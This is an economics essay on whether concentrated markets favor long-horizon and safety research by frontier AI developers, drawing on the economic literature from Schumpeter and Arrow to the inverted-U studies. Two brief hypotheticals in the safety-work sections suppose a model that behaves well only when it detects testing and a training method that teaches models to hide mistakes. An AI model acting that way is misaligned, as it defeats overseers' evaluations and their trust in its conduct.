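# Whether market concentration favors long-horizon and safety research in AI

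## The claim and the terms it depends on

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for most of a market's sales. Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about its effect on research. Some expect a dominant firm to invest more in new knowledge because it can afford to, and others expect it to invest less because it is under less pressure to. A version of this disagreement has since arisen over AI safety research, which is work meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through accident, misuse or behavior their makers did not intend.

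In its strong form, the claim is that only a developer with secure profits can afford slow safety work. It concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that train models at or near the most capable level of the day. On this view, a developer that could lose its customers to a rival next quarter will put its engineers on its next model rather than on slow safety work. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) made a milder claim. They thought concentration might lead developers to take more account of safety risks, since competition might push them to release products sooner and invest less in safety research. They still wanted antitrust authorities to keep the market open to challengers, and regulators to hold the leading developers to safety standards, much as they do with public utilities.

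The argument already appears in policy disputes. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit development.

### The argument in five premises

| Premise | Sections that test it |
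|---|---|
| 1. Slow research needs money that rivals cannot compete away. | What studies find about firm size, concentration and research |
| 2. A firm with secure profits will want to spend them on such research. | Whether a monopolist gains more or less from innovating; How innovation varies with the intensity of competition; Whether spare resources fund exploratory and precautionary work |
| 3. Safety research behaves like other research. | Whether a dominant developer captures enough of the benefit of safety work; How concentration affects the variety and checking of safety research |
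| 4. Competition moves resources from safety to speed. | How the number of racing developers affects speed and safety; What other industries show about competition and safety; What AI companies spend on safety and why |
| 5. Frontier developers have secure profits, or could have them. | How secure the profits of frontier developers are |

The first premise is about a firm's ability to fund research. Outside investors find it hard to judge a research project, so a firm may do better to pay for it out of its own profits, as Baker (2007) explains in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*. One objection is that investors have become much more willing to fund such projects. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, thinks the financing argument is much weaker now that venture capital exists.

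The second premise is separate because a firm that can pay for research may not want to. Economists have disputed this premise the longest, ever since Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist's new product partly replaces profits it already earns.

The third premise is easy to overlook. Nearly all the evidence on market structure and research concerns commercial research, where success means a better product or a cheaper process. A safety result, by contrast, may have no buyer and may even reveal a problem with something the firm sells.

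The premise about speed can hold even if the first three fail, since rivalry could shorten the testing of a new model without touching anyone's ten-year research program. And all five together still would not deliver the word "only". Governments, universities and foundations can pay for slow research too, and a common rule, meaning a speed limit or a safety duty that binds every developer at once, might remove the penalty for going slowly while leaving the number of firms alone. (*Whether rivals can agree on safety without merging* covers that alternative.)

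### Schumpeter and Nelson

The idea that research needs shelter from competition comes from Joseph Schumpeter, a Harvard economist whose *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* appeared in 1942. Economists then tended to judge an industry by how close its prices were to its costs. In the chapter *Creative Destruction* and the one after it, Schumpeter (1950) thought this was the wrong test. In his account, the competition that matters comes from new products and methods, and it threatens a firm's existence as well as its margins. He compared investing for the long run under those conditions to shooting at a target that moves in jerks. Firms therefore protect themselves with patents, secrecy, long contracts, and sometimes practices that an outsider would take for monopoly. He wrote that the main value of being the only seller lies in the protection it gives against upheaval and "the space it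 secures for long-range planning", more than in the chance to charge a monopoly price.

Schumpeter wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* that large firms tend to have better methods, but that size is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for this. He called a monopoly position "no cushion to sleep on", because a firm keeps it only by staying alert. That complicates the claim that concentration favors long-horizon and safety research in AI, since Schumpeter's large firm does research partly because its position is insecure. He also observed that a modern company sets up a research department as soon as it feels it can afford one. But the staff of that department earn their living by devising improvements, which is different from doing research that might bring a return only after a decade, if at all.

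In 1959 Richard Nelson, then at the RAND Corporation, explained why a private firm might pay for long-horizon research such as basic science, even though no one can say in advance what it will be good for. A firm that operates in many industries can use a discovery wherever it turns out to apply. A firm in one industry often has no use for the discovery, and it may not be able to sell it because the uses are still too vague to patent. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2013) quotes Nelson's remark that the firms supporting basic research have "fingers in many pies", and stresses that his point concerns the diversity of a firm's operations, not its size.

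Nelson's example was the chemical company Du Pont, which let the chemist Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no product in mind. Carothers's group noticed that a rod dipped into one of the molten compounds drew out filaments, which led to nylon. Nylon was used in textiles, cars and military hardware, all industries where Du Pont already did business. The 2019 version of *Back to Basics* confirmed the pattern in data on French firms from 2000 to 2006, where firms in more industries devoted a larger share of their research to basic research. Nelson's reasoning doesn't require the firm to dominate any of its industries.

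In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) recalled arguing that universities and public laboratories generally do basic research better than companies, because they are more used to making their findings fully public. Defenders of corporate basic research usually point to Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, where William Shockley's team developed the transistor.

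### Concentration, market power, size and security

The claim is about secure profits, but people often argue for it as though it were about concentration or big companies. A market can have any of these without the others.

Concentration is the easiest to measure. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. For four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of sales it comes to:

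40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with five equal firms scores 2,000. American authorities use the index to judge mergers, and under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1* any market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. The AI market is well above that threshold.

The index of 3,000 doesn't show how long the leader will stay ahead, because the formula uses the shares on one date and ignores which firm holds which. If the leader and the smallest firm changed places next year, the index would still be 3,000, although the leader would have lost three quarters of its share. A market with the same leader for twenty years can have the same index throughout as one whose leader changes every year. The index can also rise while the leader's position gets worse. If the two smallest firms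 merge, it rises by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points, to 3,400, and the leader then faces two rivals with 30 percent each instead of one.

How long a firm keeps its lead matters a great deal for slow research. Suppose a project takes ten years and pays its sponsor only if the sponsor still leads at the end. Two firms could each have a 40 percent market share today but differ widely in their chances of leading that long. A firm with a 90 percent chance of keeping its lead each year has about a 35 percent chance of keeping it for all ten years (0.9 to the tenth power). With a 70 percent chance each year, the figure is under 3 percent.

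Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above cost. The usual measure is the Lerner index, after the economist Abba Lerner:

L = (P − MC) / P

Here P is the price and MC is marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. A developer that charges $10 for a quantity of model output that costs $4 to produce has an index of 0.6. A firm with no power over its price has an index of zero.

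Having few sellers does not guarantee market power. Two firms that sell an identical service and keep undercutting each other can drive the price down to marginal cost, which gives a Lerner index of zero in a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 5,000. In another textbook model, Antoine Augustin Cournot's, firms choose how much to produce. The average Lerner index, weighted by market share, then equals the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (on a scale from 0 to 1) divided by the elasticity of demand. The elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. For the four firms above, an elasticity of 1.5 gives an average margin of 20 percent, and an elasticity of 3 gives 10 percent.

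A developer with a high margin may still make no profit. Vipra and Korinek note that foundation models, large models that other firms can adapt to many uses, cost a great deal to train and very little to run. If each unit costs the same to supply, a developer with annual sales of $10 billion, running costs of $4 billion, and training costs and salaries of $8 billion has a Lerner index of 0.6 but loses $2 billion a year. It earns no rent, the economists' word for profit above what is needed to keep a firm in the market. The claim about safety depends on rent that lasts.

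Firm size means a firm's total resources, whatever their source. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek considered OpenAI the clear leader in foundation models and Google's AI unit second, though Google's parent company was far larger than OpenAI. A company like Google's parent can pay for long-horizon AI research out of advertising revenue, even with a small share of the chatbot market. Economists use the term "organizational slack" for resources beyond what a firm's current output requires.

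Security from entry is the hardest of the four to observe because it concerns what would happen if another firm tried to win the leader's customers. In a contestable market, a newcomer or an existing rival could quickly take the leader's sales, however few firms there are now. Shapiro points out that when customers have strong brand loyalty or high switching costs, even a better product wins few sales. He also says that contestability has no direct relation to concentration.

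Three American carmakers emerged from the shakeout of the early 1920s with over 80 percent of sales, which puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 2,100, but according to Schumpeter, any lapse in quality would have brought in new competitors. His opposite example is a grocer in a village on the Ohio who is a true monopolist for hours or perhaps days during a flood.

### Where the benefit goes

A firm that has the money for a project and expects to survive still has to decide whether the project is worth it *to the firm*. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer, but the developer pays nothing unless the law requires it to. A firm internalizes such a cost when it bears the cost itself and therefore counts it when deciding.

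A public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A published method for detecting when a model is lying is close to a public good. Appropriability is the share of a discovery's benefits that the firm that funded it can keep. With *a* as that share, *B* as the total benefit and *C* as the cost, a project is worthwhile for society if *B* is greater than *C*, but for the firm only if *a* × *B* is greater than *C*. For example, if a safety result costs $20 million and is worth $100 million, society gains $80 million overall, but a firm that keeps a tenth of the benefit loses $10 million.

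According to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), economists generally presume that without government support, failures of this sort leave scientific and technical knowledge underfunded. Using French data, Akcigit and colleagues estimated that firms fail to internalize 68 percent of the benefits that basic research spreads across industries.

Raising *a* as a remedy has a drawback, however, because it can limit who benefits from the research. Nelson objects to patents on basic science because the holder can keep other researchers from building on a finding. A developer that keeps a safety technique secret likewise keeps others from building on it, and the technique protects only that developer's users.

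### Four kinds of safety work

"Safety research" covers activities with very different economics, and the five premises do not apply equally to all of them.

*Product-improving safety work* makes the model on sale more reliable, and customers will pay for it. One example is training a model to make fewer factual errors, which matters to a law firm because it needs a model that does not invent court rulings. The developer keeps much of the benefit, and competition from more reliable models gives it a reason to do the work quickly. If customers can tell which models are reliable, this work probably does not need a market protected from competition.

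*Release precautions* are tests and safeguards that take time or money before a model is used or sold. For example, a developer might hold back a finished model for a month while specialists check whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The delay costs the developer more if a rival will launch in the meantime, and most of the people it protects are not customers. Whether concentration favors release precautions depends almost entirely on whether competition moves resources from safety to speed. Schumpeter's space for long-range planning has little bearing on a delay as short as a month.

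*Long-horizon safety research* produces results that take years to arrive and are useful to every developer. Much interpretability research, the attempt to work out from a model's internal computations why it answers as it does, belongs here. The claim applies most naturally to this kind of research, since a secure firm can wait for results. But the results also help the firm's rivals, and security alone gives it no reason to help them. Nelson's argument might supply a reason to do the research anyway, since a developer whose single model runs products in dozens of industries could use a better understanding of that model in all of them.

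*Adverse findings* are results that could show a developer's own product or method to be unsafe. For example, a team might find that its company's model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. A dominant firm has the most sales to lose from such a finding, while a competitor or a university laboratory might be eager to publish it. The profits that would fund the research therefore also give the firm a reason to avoid it or withhold the results. Concentration may also leave fewer well-equipped outsiders to look for such problems.

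A single project can fall into more than one of these categories. A technique for inspecting a model's internals can start as long-horizon research, produce an adverse finding, and end up as a selling point. Economists have the same trouble separating basic research from applied research. Akcigit and colleagues cite Nathan Rosenberg's doubts about whether anyone can do so reliably, and they worry that firms would relabel projects to collect a higher subsidy. AI developers gain some goodwill by labeling work "safety", so a large safety budget may contain a lot of product-improving work and very little long-horizon research.

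## Whether a monopolist gains more or less from innovating

Arrow (1962) concluded in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a monopolist gains less from an invention, whether large or small, than an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry.

### Arrow's comparison

For example, suppose the price in a market is 100 minus the quantity sold, so sellers can sell 20 units at a price of 80, or 40 units at 60. Each unit costs 60 to make, and an invention lowers that cost to 50.

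In a competitive industry, firms undercut one another until the price reaches 60 and nobody makes a profit. Buyers take 40 units at that price. An inventor with a patent can charge these firms a royalty of 10 per unit, but no more, because at a higher royalty they would keep using the old method. The price stays at 60 and sales at 40, so the inventor collects 400.

A monopolist with a unit cost of 60 does best by charging 80. It sells 20 units, makes 20 on each, and earns 400, which equals the inventor's royalties only by coincidence. When its cost falls to 50, its best price is 75, and it earns 25 on each of 25 units, or 625. So the invention is worth only 225 to the monopolist.

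Society would gain 450 if the product sold at its new cost of 50. Buyers would save 10 on each of the 40 units they already buy, for a total of 400. They would also buy 10 more units, which together are worth 50 more to them than they cost to make. Even the competitive inventor therefore has too little reason to invent. Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies not guided by profit and loss would have to pay for some research.

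The monopolist gains less partly because it sells less. A saving of 10 per unit is worth 400 on the competitive industry's 40 units, but at most 250 on the monopolist's 25. It also gains less because the new profit replaces the 400 it was already earning. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, credits the economist Jean Tirole with naming this the "replacement effect".

The replacement effect is easiest to see with a much bigger invention. If the cost fell to 10, a single seller's best price would be 55, which is below the old cost of 60, so the old method could no longer compete. Arrow called such an invention drastic. Its owner would earn 2,025, but the monopolist would give up its old profit of 400 and gain only 1,625. The monopolist's disadvantage grows in money, from 175 to 400, but shrinks in proportion, because it now gains 80 percent of what the competitive inventor would,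 up from 56 percent. Arrow proved that both patterns hold generally, so a monopolist's reluctance matters relatively less for the largest breakthroughs.

Arrow defined monopoly strictly, as a market in which only the monopolist can invent. He regarded a temporary monopoly, which newcomers could challenge with their own inventions, as closer to competition. This poses a problem for the claim about secure developers, because security from rivals is what weakens the incentive to innovate in his model.

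Arrow's result covers cheaper ways of making the same product, but AI developers compete largely through new products. A monopolist can sell a new product next to the old one and set both prices. Chen and Schwartz (2013), in *Product Innovation Incentives*, showed that this can make the new product worth more to the monopolist than to a competitor, reversing Arrow's ranking. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, found that the ranking can also reverse when the new product is a cheaper, lower-quality version of the old. The monopolist can then raise the price of the better version without losing as many buyers. Consumers were still worse off under monopoly in every case they analyzed, even where only a monopolist would have introduced the product. Gilbert notes that if the new product makes the old one obsolete, the monopolist loses the advantage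 of selling both, and a competitor again has more to gain.

### When a rival might get the invention first

Arrow's monopolist can wait because no one else is looking for the invention. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled a monopolist facing a newcomer who is looking for it too. As Gilbert describes the model, the two firms compete for a patent, and the one that spends more on research is certain to win it.

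The smaller invention lowers the cost from 60 to 50. If the newcomer wins the patent, it can charge just under 60, which the incumbent can't match without a loss. The newcomer then makes all 40 sales and earns about 400, while the incumbent earns nothing. If the incumbent wins, it remains the only seller and earns 625. The newcomer will therefore spend up to 400 to win the patent, and the incumbent up to 625.

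| Who gets the invention | Profit without it | Profit with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor licensing to a competitive industry | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Monopolist that nobody can challenge | 400 | 625 | 225 |
| Monopolist whose rival would otherwise get it | 0 | 625 | 625 |

The threat of entry reverses Arrow's ranking. The incumbent outbids the newcomer for the patent whenever one firm owning both methods would earn more than two firms competing. Even if the incumbent shelved the invention, it would keep earning 400 instead of nothing, so keeping the patent from a rival is worth as much to it as the newcomer would pay.

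Gilbert acknowledges that the result depends on several conditions. The patent must block every other way into the market, and the monopolist must face no competition in the old technology. If the market already has many similar firms and the cost saving is small, a newcomer may have the stronger incentive to invest.

The two firms must also be unable to make a deal afterwards, a point Gilbert credits to Stephen Salant, who made it in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982). Suppose the newcomer wins the patent and can sell it to the incumbent. The patent would earn the newcomer 400 and the incumbent 625, so a sale creates a gain of 225. If they split that gain equally, the newcomer sells for 512.50. The incumbent then has no reason to spend more than 512.50 on winning the patent, because it can buy it later at that price, and winning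 is worth the same amount to the newcomer.

The most damaging objection is that research spending buys only a chance of success. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1982) presents a model in which spending more raises a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment. Suppose the drastic invention is worth 2,025 a year to whichever firm finds it. Until then, the incumbent earns 400 a year and the newcomer earns nothing. Finding it sooner brings the newcomer entirely new income, but the incumbent's new income replaces the 400 it already earns. The incumbent therefore spends less than the newcomer, which is the replacement effect again.

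Reinganum's objection has limits too. Gilbert reports that when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to construct examples with uncertain research in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the newcomer. Incumbents generally seem to compete hardest for modest improvements that a rival could otherwise use against them, and least for uncertain work that would replace their own products.

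### Contestability, appropriability and synergies

Shapiro argues that Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible, and he organizes the subject around three principles. A firm has more incentive to innovate when it can win or protect profitable sales by offering customers something better (contestability) and when it can capture more of the value its innovation creates (appropriability). It may also be better able to innovate when it combines complementary assets (synergies), such as a drug company's laboratory and its skill in getting drugs approved.

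For the incentive to innovate, he writes the gain in profit as

ΔΠ = X₀ΔM + M₀ΔX + ΔMΔX

where X₀ and M₀ are the firm's sales and profit per unit if it does not innovate, and ΔX and ΔM are the changes that innovation brings. Arrow's secure monopolist has X₀ = 20 and M₀ = 20, and both rise by 5. Its gain is 100 + 100 + 25, or 225. For the threatened monopolist, X₀ and M₀ are zero, because failing to innovate means losing the market. Its gain is 25 × 25, or 625. The formula is the same in both cases, and all that changes is what happens to a firm that stands still.

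Appropriability can reverse Arrow's ranking without any threat of entry. His competitive inventor could license the whole industry. Suppose instead that eight equal firms share the 40 units, and that one of them finds the cheaper method but can neither license it nor expand. It saves 10 on five units, a total of 50, which is much less than the monopolist's 225. Arrow himself thought greater appropriability was the only ground for expecting a monopoly to have the stronger incentive. For safety results that nobody can patent or sell, it may be an important one. (*Whether a dominant developer captures enough of the benefit of safety work* covers who benefits.)

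*Comment on "Competition and Innovation"* (Whinston, 2012) distinguishes competition before an innovation from competition after it. Arrow was concerned with the first, which lowers the profit of a firm that doesn't innovate, and Schumpeter with the second, which lowers the reward for innovating. A change that intensifies both can increase or reduce research, which is one source of the inverted-U relationship that some economists find between competition and innovation.

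A merger is a more specific change, and both economists think its effects are easier to predict. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $100 million of profit, $60 million of it from a rival's customers. If the two developers merge, the combined company would have earned that $60 million anyway, so the new model adds only $40 million. Shapiro likens the effect to a tax on the new product. His main example is Genzyme's merger with Novazyme, the only other company working on enzyme replacement for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The Federal Trade Commission decided in 2004 not to challenge the merger, partly because economists had found no general causal link between competition and innovation. Shapiro thinks the Commission should have presumed harm unless the companies could show offsetting benefits.

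Whinston points out that a merger can instead strengthen the incentive to do research when one firm's research helps another, because the merged firm counts a benefit that the separate firms would have ignored. He also warns that a merger may strengthen the incentive for one type of research and weaken it for another. That possibility is important here because safety research includes several types of work.

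### The profit lost while changing methods

Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2012), in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, offer a different reason why monopolists innovate less. Firms often have trouble fitting a new technology into what they already do, and may have to cut output for a while. These "switchover disruptions" hurt a monopolist more because its higher margin means it gives up more profit on every sale it loses or delays.

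If the figures in Arrow's comparison are annual and the change stops production for three months, the monopolist loses 100, a quarter of its yearly profit of 400, while a competitive firm selling at cost loses nothing. The monopolist loses the 100 only once but benefits from the lower cost every year, so the disruption matters most when the benefit is small, short-lived or uncertain. A safer method that customers can't tell from the old one would bring the firm little or no extra revenue to offset the lost profit.

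### What the models imply for safety work

None of these economists was writing about AI safety, so applying their models to it is an inference. The results differ considerably across the four kinds of safety work.

A dominant developer loses nothing from safety work that improves its present models, such as training that makes them more reliable, because the work adds to the models' value instead of replacing them. The developer can also apply each improvement across a large volume of sales. A secure monopolist may still do less of this work than a threatened one, because most of its customers would stay without it.

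The case for the secure firm is strongest on release precautions. Suppose the profits in the table are in millions of dollars a year, and a developer delays a new model by a month for testing. A secure monopolist goes on selling its old model, so the delay costs it a twelfth of 225, or about $19 million. The delay costs a newcomer with nothing else to sell about $33 million, and an incumbent whose rival would take the whole market in the meantime about $52 million. The replacement effect, which weakens the secure firm's incentive to innovate, also makes it more willing to delay a release. It is less willing to withdraw a model already on sale, because it would then lose current profit.

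An incumbent's incentive to fund long-horizon safety research depends heavily on what the research finds. A better understanding of how models work could improve whatever the developer is selling ten years from now without replacing anything. Research into a different and safer way of building models could make the developer's existing models and expertise obsolete. The Gilbert and Newbery argument gives an incumbent little reason to fund either kind, since it assumes that the winner is certain and can exclude everyone else, while this research is highly uncertain and its results are useful to every developer. An incumbent that did get exclusive rights to a safer method might shelve it.

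The replacement effect is most worrying for adverse findings, because they put existing sales at risk and may bring in no new revenue.

Suppose a developer earns $400 million a year from models trained by one main method, and its researchers begin to suspect that the method teaches models to hide their mistakes. A safer method produces models that cost the same to run and that customers like equally well, but the developer would have to withdraw its products for three months to retrain them. If no rival can take its customers, switching loses the developer $100 million during the changeover and leaves its annual earnings unchanged afterward. A newcomer that already used the safer method could gain up to $400 million a year by publishing the finding, if customers believed it and moved. If the incumbent expects this, it can protect $400 million a year by giving up $100 million to switch first.

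A fairly strong reply is that the secure developer also has the most to lose from an accident. Suppose the flaw carries a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would cost the developer ten years of profit. Ignoring interest, the expected loss is $400 million, four times the cost of switching. A developer that understood this would want to investigate, and would probably change its method. But the calculation includes only the harm the developer itself would suffer, and the developer would still have no reason to tell anyone else. Publishing the finding before the new models were ready could drive customers away. So the replacement effect may discourage publication more than it discourages investigation.

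More rivals would not necessarily help. If every frontier developer trains its models the same way, the finding threatens every developer's sales, and each has a reason to keep quiet about it. The pressure then has to come from someone whose income doesn't depend on the method.

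## How innovation varies with the intensity of competition

Arrow compared a monopoly with a fully competitive industry, but most industries lie somewhere in between. In 1967 Frederic Scherer found signs among large American companies that innovation first rises with competition and then falls, a pattern economists call an inverted U. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) explained the pattern with a model and tested it on British firms. Both sides of the argument over AI and antitrust now cite this work.

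### Level firms and laggards

In the model, every industry has two firms that sell the same product. The firms are either level, with equal production costs, or one step apart. The gap never grows beyond one step, because if the leader innovated again, the laggard would automatically copy the leader's previous technology. The leader therefore gains nothing from more research and does none.

Customers in each industry spend 1 a year in total. A leader prices at the laggard's cost, takes all the sales and earns a profit of π₁, while the laggard earns nothing. If each step doubles productivity, π₁ is 0.5. What level firms earn depends on how hard they compete:

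π₀ = (1 − δ)π₁

Here π₀ is the profit of each level firm and δ is the intensity of competition. At δ = 0.5 the two firms collude perfectly and split the leader's profit between them. At δ = 1 they undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

A level firm that moves ahead raises its profit from (1 − δ)π₁ to π₁, a gain of δπ₁. Tougher competition increases this gain because it lowers the profit from staying level. Aghion and colleagues called this the escape-competition effect. It is closely related to Arrow's replacement effect, since a firm that earns little profit has little to replace when it innovates.

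A laggard that catches up goes from earning nothing to earning (1 − δ)π₁ and gains a chance of taking the lead later. Fiercer competition shrinks this reward, so the laggard does less research, which is known as the Schumpeterian effect.

Each firm chooses a research rate *n*, the average number of steps it makes per year, at a yearly cost of n²/2. A laggard also catches up at a rate *h* without doing any research, by copying. If firms don't discount future profits, their best choices are

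n₀ = √(h² + 2δπ₁) − h

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

where n₀ is the research rate of each level firm and n₋₁ is the laggard's. A higher δ raises n₀. It affects the laggard only through n₀, and a higher n₀ lowers n₋₁.

Competition also changes how many industries are in each state. A level industry stops being level when either firm moves ahead, which happens at a rate of 2n₀. An unlevel industry becomes level again at a rate of n₋₁ + h. In the long run as many industries must move one way as the other, which gives a total rate of innovation of

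I = 4n₀(n₋₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

For example, with π₁ = 0.5 and h = 0.3:

| Competition (δ) | Each level firm (n₀) | Laggard, with copying (n₋₁ + h) | Industries that are level | Total (I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 27% | 0.790 |

When competition is weak, many industries are level, and a little more competition makes both firms in each of them innovate faster. If competition is fierce, one firm in a level industry soon pulls ahead, so there are more industries where further innovation depends on a discouraged laggard. Total innovation peaks where n₀ = √((h² + 2π₁)/3), which in this example is at δ = 0.725.

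The inverted U depends on how fast laggards can copy (*h*). With π₁ at 0.5, it appears only if *h* is between about 0.14 and 0.47. More competition always reduces innovation if copying is slower than that, and always increases it if copying is faster.

The rise and fall is also small, about 2 percent in the example. For any values of *h* and π₁ that produce an inverted U, both ends of the curve are at most about 9 percent below the peak. Since industries move in both directions equally often, half of the innovations in the total consist of a laggard matching what its rival could already do.

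### The British evidence

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the average number of US patents per firm, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited more often. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average Lerner index, which they estimated as operating profits minus the cost of capital, divided by sales. A value of 1 means price equals marginal cost. The industries ranged from 0.87 to 0.99.

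The fitted curve peaks at about 0.95, a profit margin of about 5 percent, which is close to the median industry's. According to the published coefficients, an industry at 0.87 would produce about 70 percent fewer weighted patents than at the peak, and one at 0.99 about 30 percent fewer. The simple model cannot generate differences nearly this large, so even if the curve is right, the model explains its shape much better than how much patenting varies along it.

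Causation could also run the other way, since a successful innovator may drive out its rivals and raise its margin. To correct for this, Aghion and colleagues used policies that had changed competition for reasons unrelated to innovation: the privatizations of the Thatcher years, the European Single Market program, and remedies that followed investigations by Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission. These policies affected different industries in different years. The curve hardly changed after the correction.

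Two further predictions fit the data. Technology gaps were wider in more competitive industries, and the inverted U was steeper where firms were close to level in technology. When Aghion and colleagues replaced patents with research spending, the curve had the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

### What later studies found

*Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi, 2013) repeated the test on publicly traded American manufacturers. It used exchange rates to isolate changes in competition that came from abroad, and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation. Hashmi's 2011 draft, which covered 7,789 firms and used other measures of foreign competition, found a positive one.

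Hashmi reconciled each result with the British one by adjusting the model. The draft assumed that American industries were more level than British ones, and the published article assumed the opposite. Because the model can fit either result, it isn't much of a guide to a new industry unless someone first measures how level that industry's firms are. The peak doesn't transfer easily either, because the average American industry in the draft's data scored 0.76 on the competition measure, well below the least competitive British one.

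*Innovation and Competition* (Correa, 2012) reexamined the British data and found a break in the early 1980s. Innovation rose with competition from 1973 to 1982, but there was no relationship from 1983 to 1994. *Innovation and Competition in a Memory Process* (Correa, 2010) suggests a possible reason. In October 1982 the United States set up a specialized court for patent appeals, and critics say this made weaker patents easier to obtain. If so, patents before and after that date don't measure the same thing. The evidence for the break is fairly thin, however. In the 2010 paper it came from five industries, with about 50 observations on each side of the break, and a sample that small can easily miss a real relationship.

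The statistician Andrew Gelman worried instead that a quadratic curve has to turn down somewhere even if the data only level off. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship"*, fitted a more flexible curve, and to his evident surprise the inverted U held up with a probability above 99 percent, but only on the assumption that every industry's curve has the same shape. In a longer account, *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), he points out that there are few observations at high levels of competition, so a couple of industries determine the downward slope. He also doubts that changes in an industry's patent count track changes in its innovation. The large number of patents in furniture bothered him too, but he had read the British industry codes as American ones, and Correa's list shows that the industry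 is chemicals.

Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, reviewed the studies that followed. They list support for the inverted U from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, but a positive relationship in Sweden, Japan and Spain. They conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, but that on average the relationship is more positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the original study, so the first conclusion deserves some caution. The second has independent support from Correa Allamand and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, who found faster technological progress in more competitive American manufacturing industries, measured by either patents or productivity.

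The estimate of the exact level of competition at which innovation peaks is probably unreliable. The evidence better supports the idea that firms respond to competition according to their position. It gives little support to the view that more market power generally brings more innovation.

### Where frontier AI would lie

Several frontier developers sell models of similar ability, so they look more like evenly matched rivals than like a leader and a laggard. If they are, more competition should bring more innovation. The BBVA Foundation quotes Aghion making the general point that firms nearer the technological frontier respond more positively to competition.

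Aghion and colleagues showed that a higher *h* moves the peak toward fiercer competition, so fast copying also makes an industry more likely to be on the rising part of the curve. But fast copying makes a lead worth less, so level firms do less research. If *h* doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 in the middle row of the table, each level firm's research rate drops from 0.60 to 0.44.

The model is less useful for testing whether research needs secure profits. Level firms do the most research at δ = 1, where they earn nothing. Someone must be paying for that research, and the model doesn't include financing. It simply assumes that a firm can fund any project worth more than it costs, which is the very thing that defenders of secure profits dispute. (*How secure the profits of frontier developers are* covers the developers' market shares and finances.)

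A 2002 working-paper version of the study addressed this question more directly. It predicted that firms under more pressure from debt would innovate more, especially where competition was weak, and reported that the British data supported this. This suggests that financial comfort can reduce a firm's effort. The prediction shouldn't carry much weight, though, because the 2005 article left it out.

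### Why one curve cannot describe two kinds of effort

The larger problem is that the model has only one kind of innovation. Each innovation makes a firm more productive and therefore more profitable, and the firm chooses only how fast to innovate. An AI developer also has to choose how to divide its effort between capability and safety, and a curve for total innovation doesn't show how competition affects that division.

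A minimal version with two outputs shows why. Suppose a developer chooses *n*, its rate of progress on capability, and *s*, its rate of progress on safety, to make the following as large as possible:

nG + sR − ½(n² + s²) − kns

*G* is what the developer gains from a step in capability, and *R* is what it gains from a step in safety. The number *k*, which is less than 1, measures how much the two kinds of work compete for the same researchers, computers and time. The best choices are

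n = (G − kR) / (1 − k²)

s = (R − kG) / (1 − k²)

provided neither is negative. With k = 0.5, three cases look like this:

| Case | G | R | Capability (n) | Safety (s) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak competition | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Competition raises only the gain from capability | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Competition raises both gains | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If competition raises only the gain from capability, total innovation rises by a quarter but safety work falls by half. This would look like a success if judged by total innovation alone. If competition raises both gains equally, safety work rises by half. The escape-competition effect operates in both cases, and the results differ only because of *R*, which the 2005 model doesn't include.

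*R* should rise with competition when safety work improves the product. It is low for long-horizon safety research, and faster copying by rivals lowers it further. It may be negative for research that produces adverse findings, in which case the developer does none of that research voluntarily at any level of competition. Release precautions probably have a high *k*, because they delay sales.

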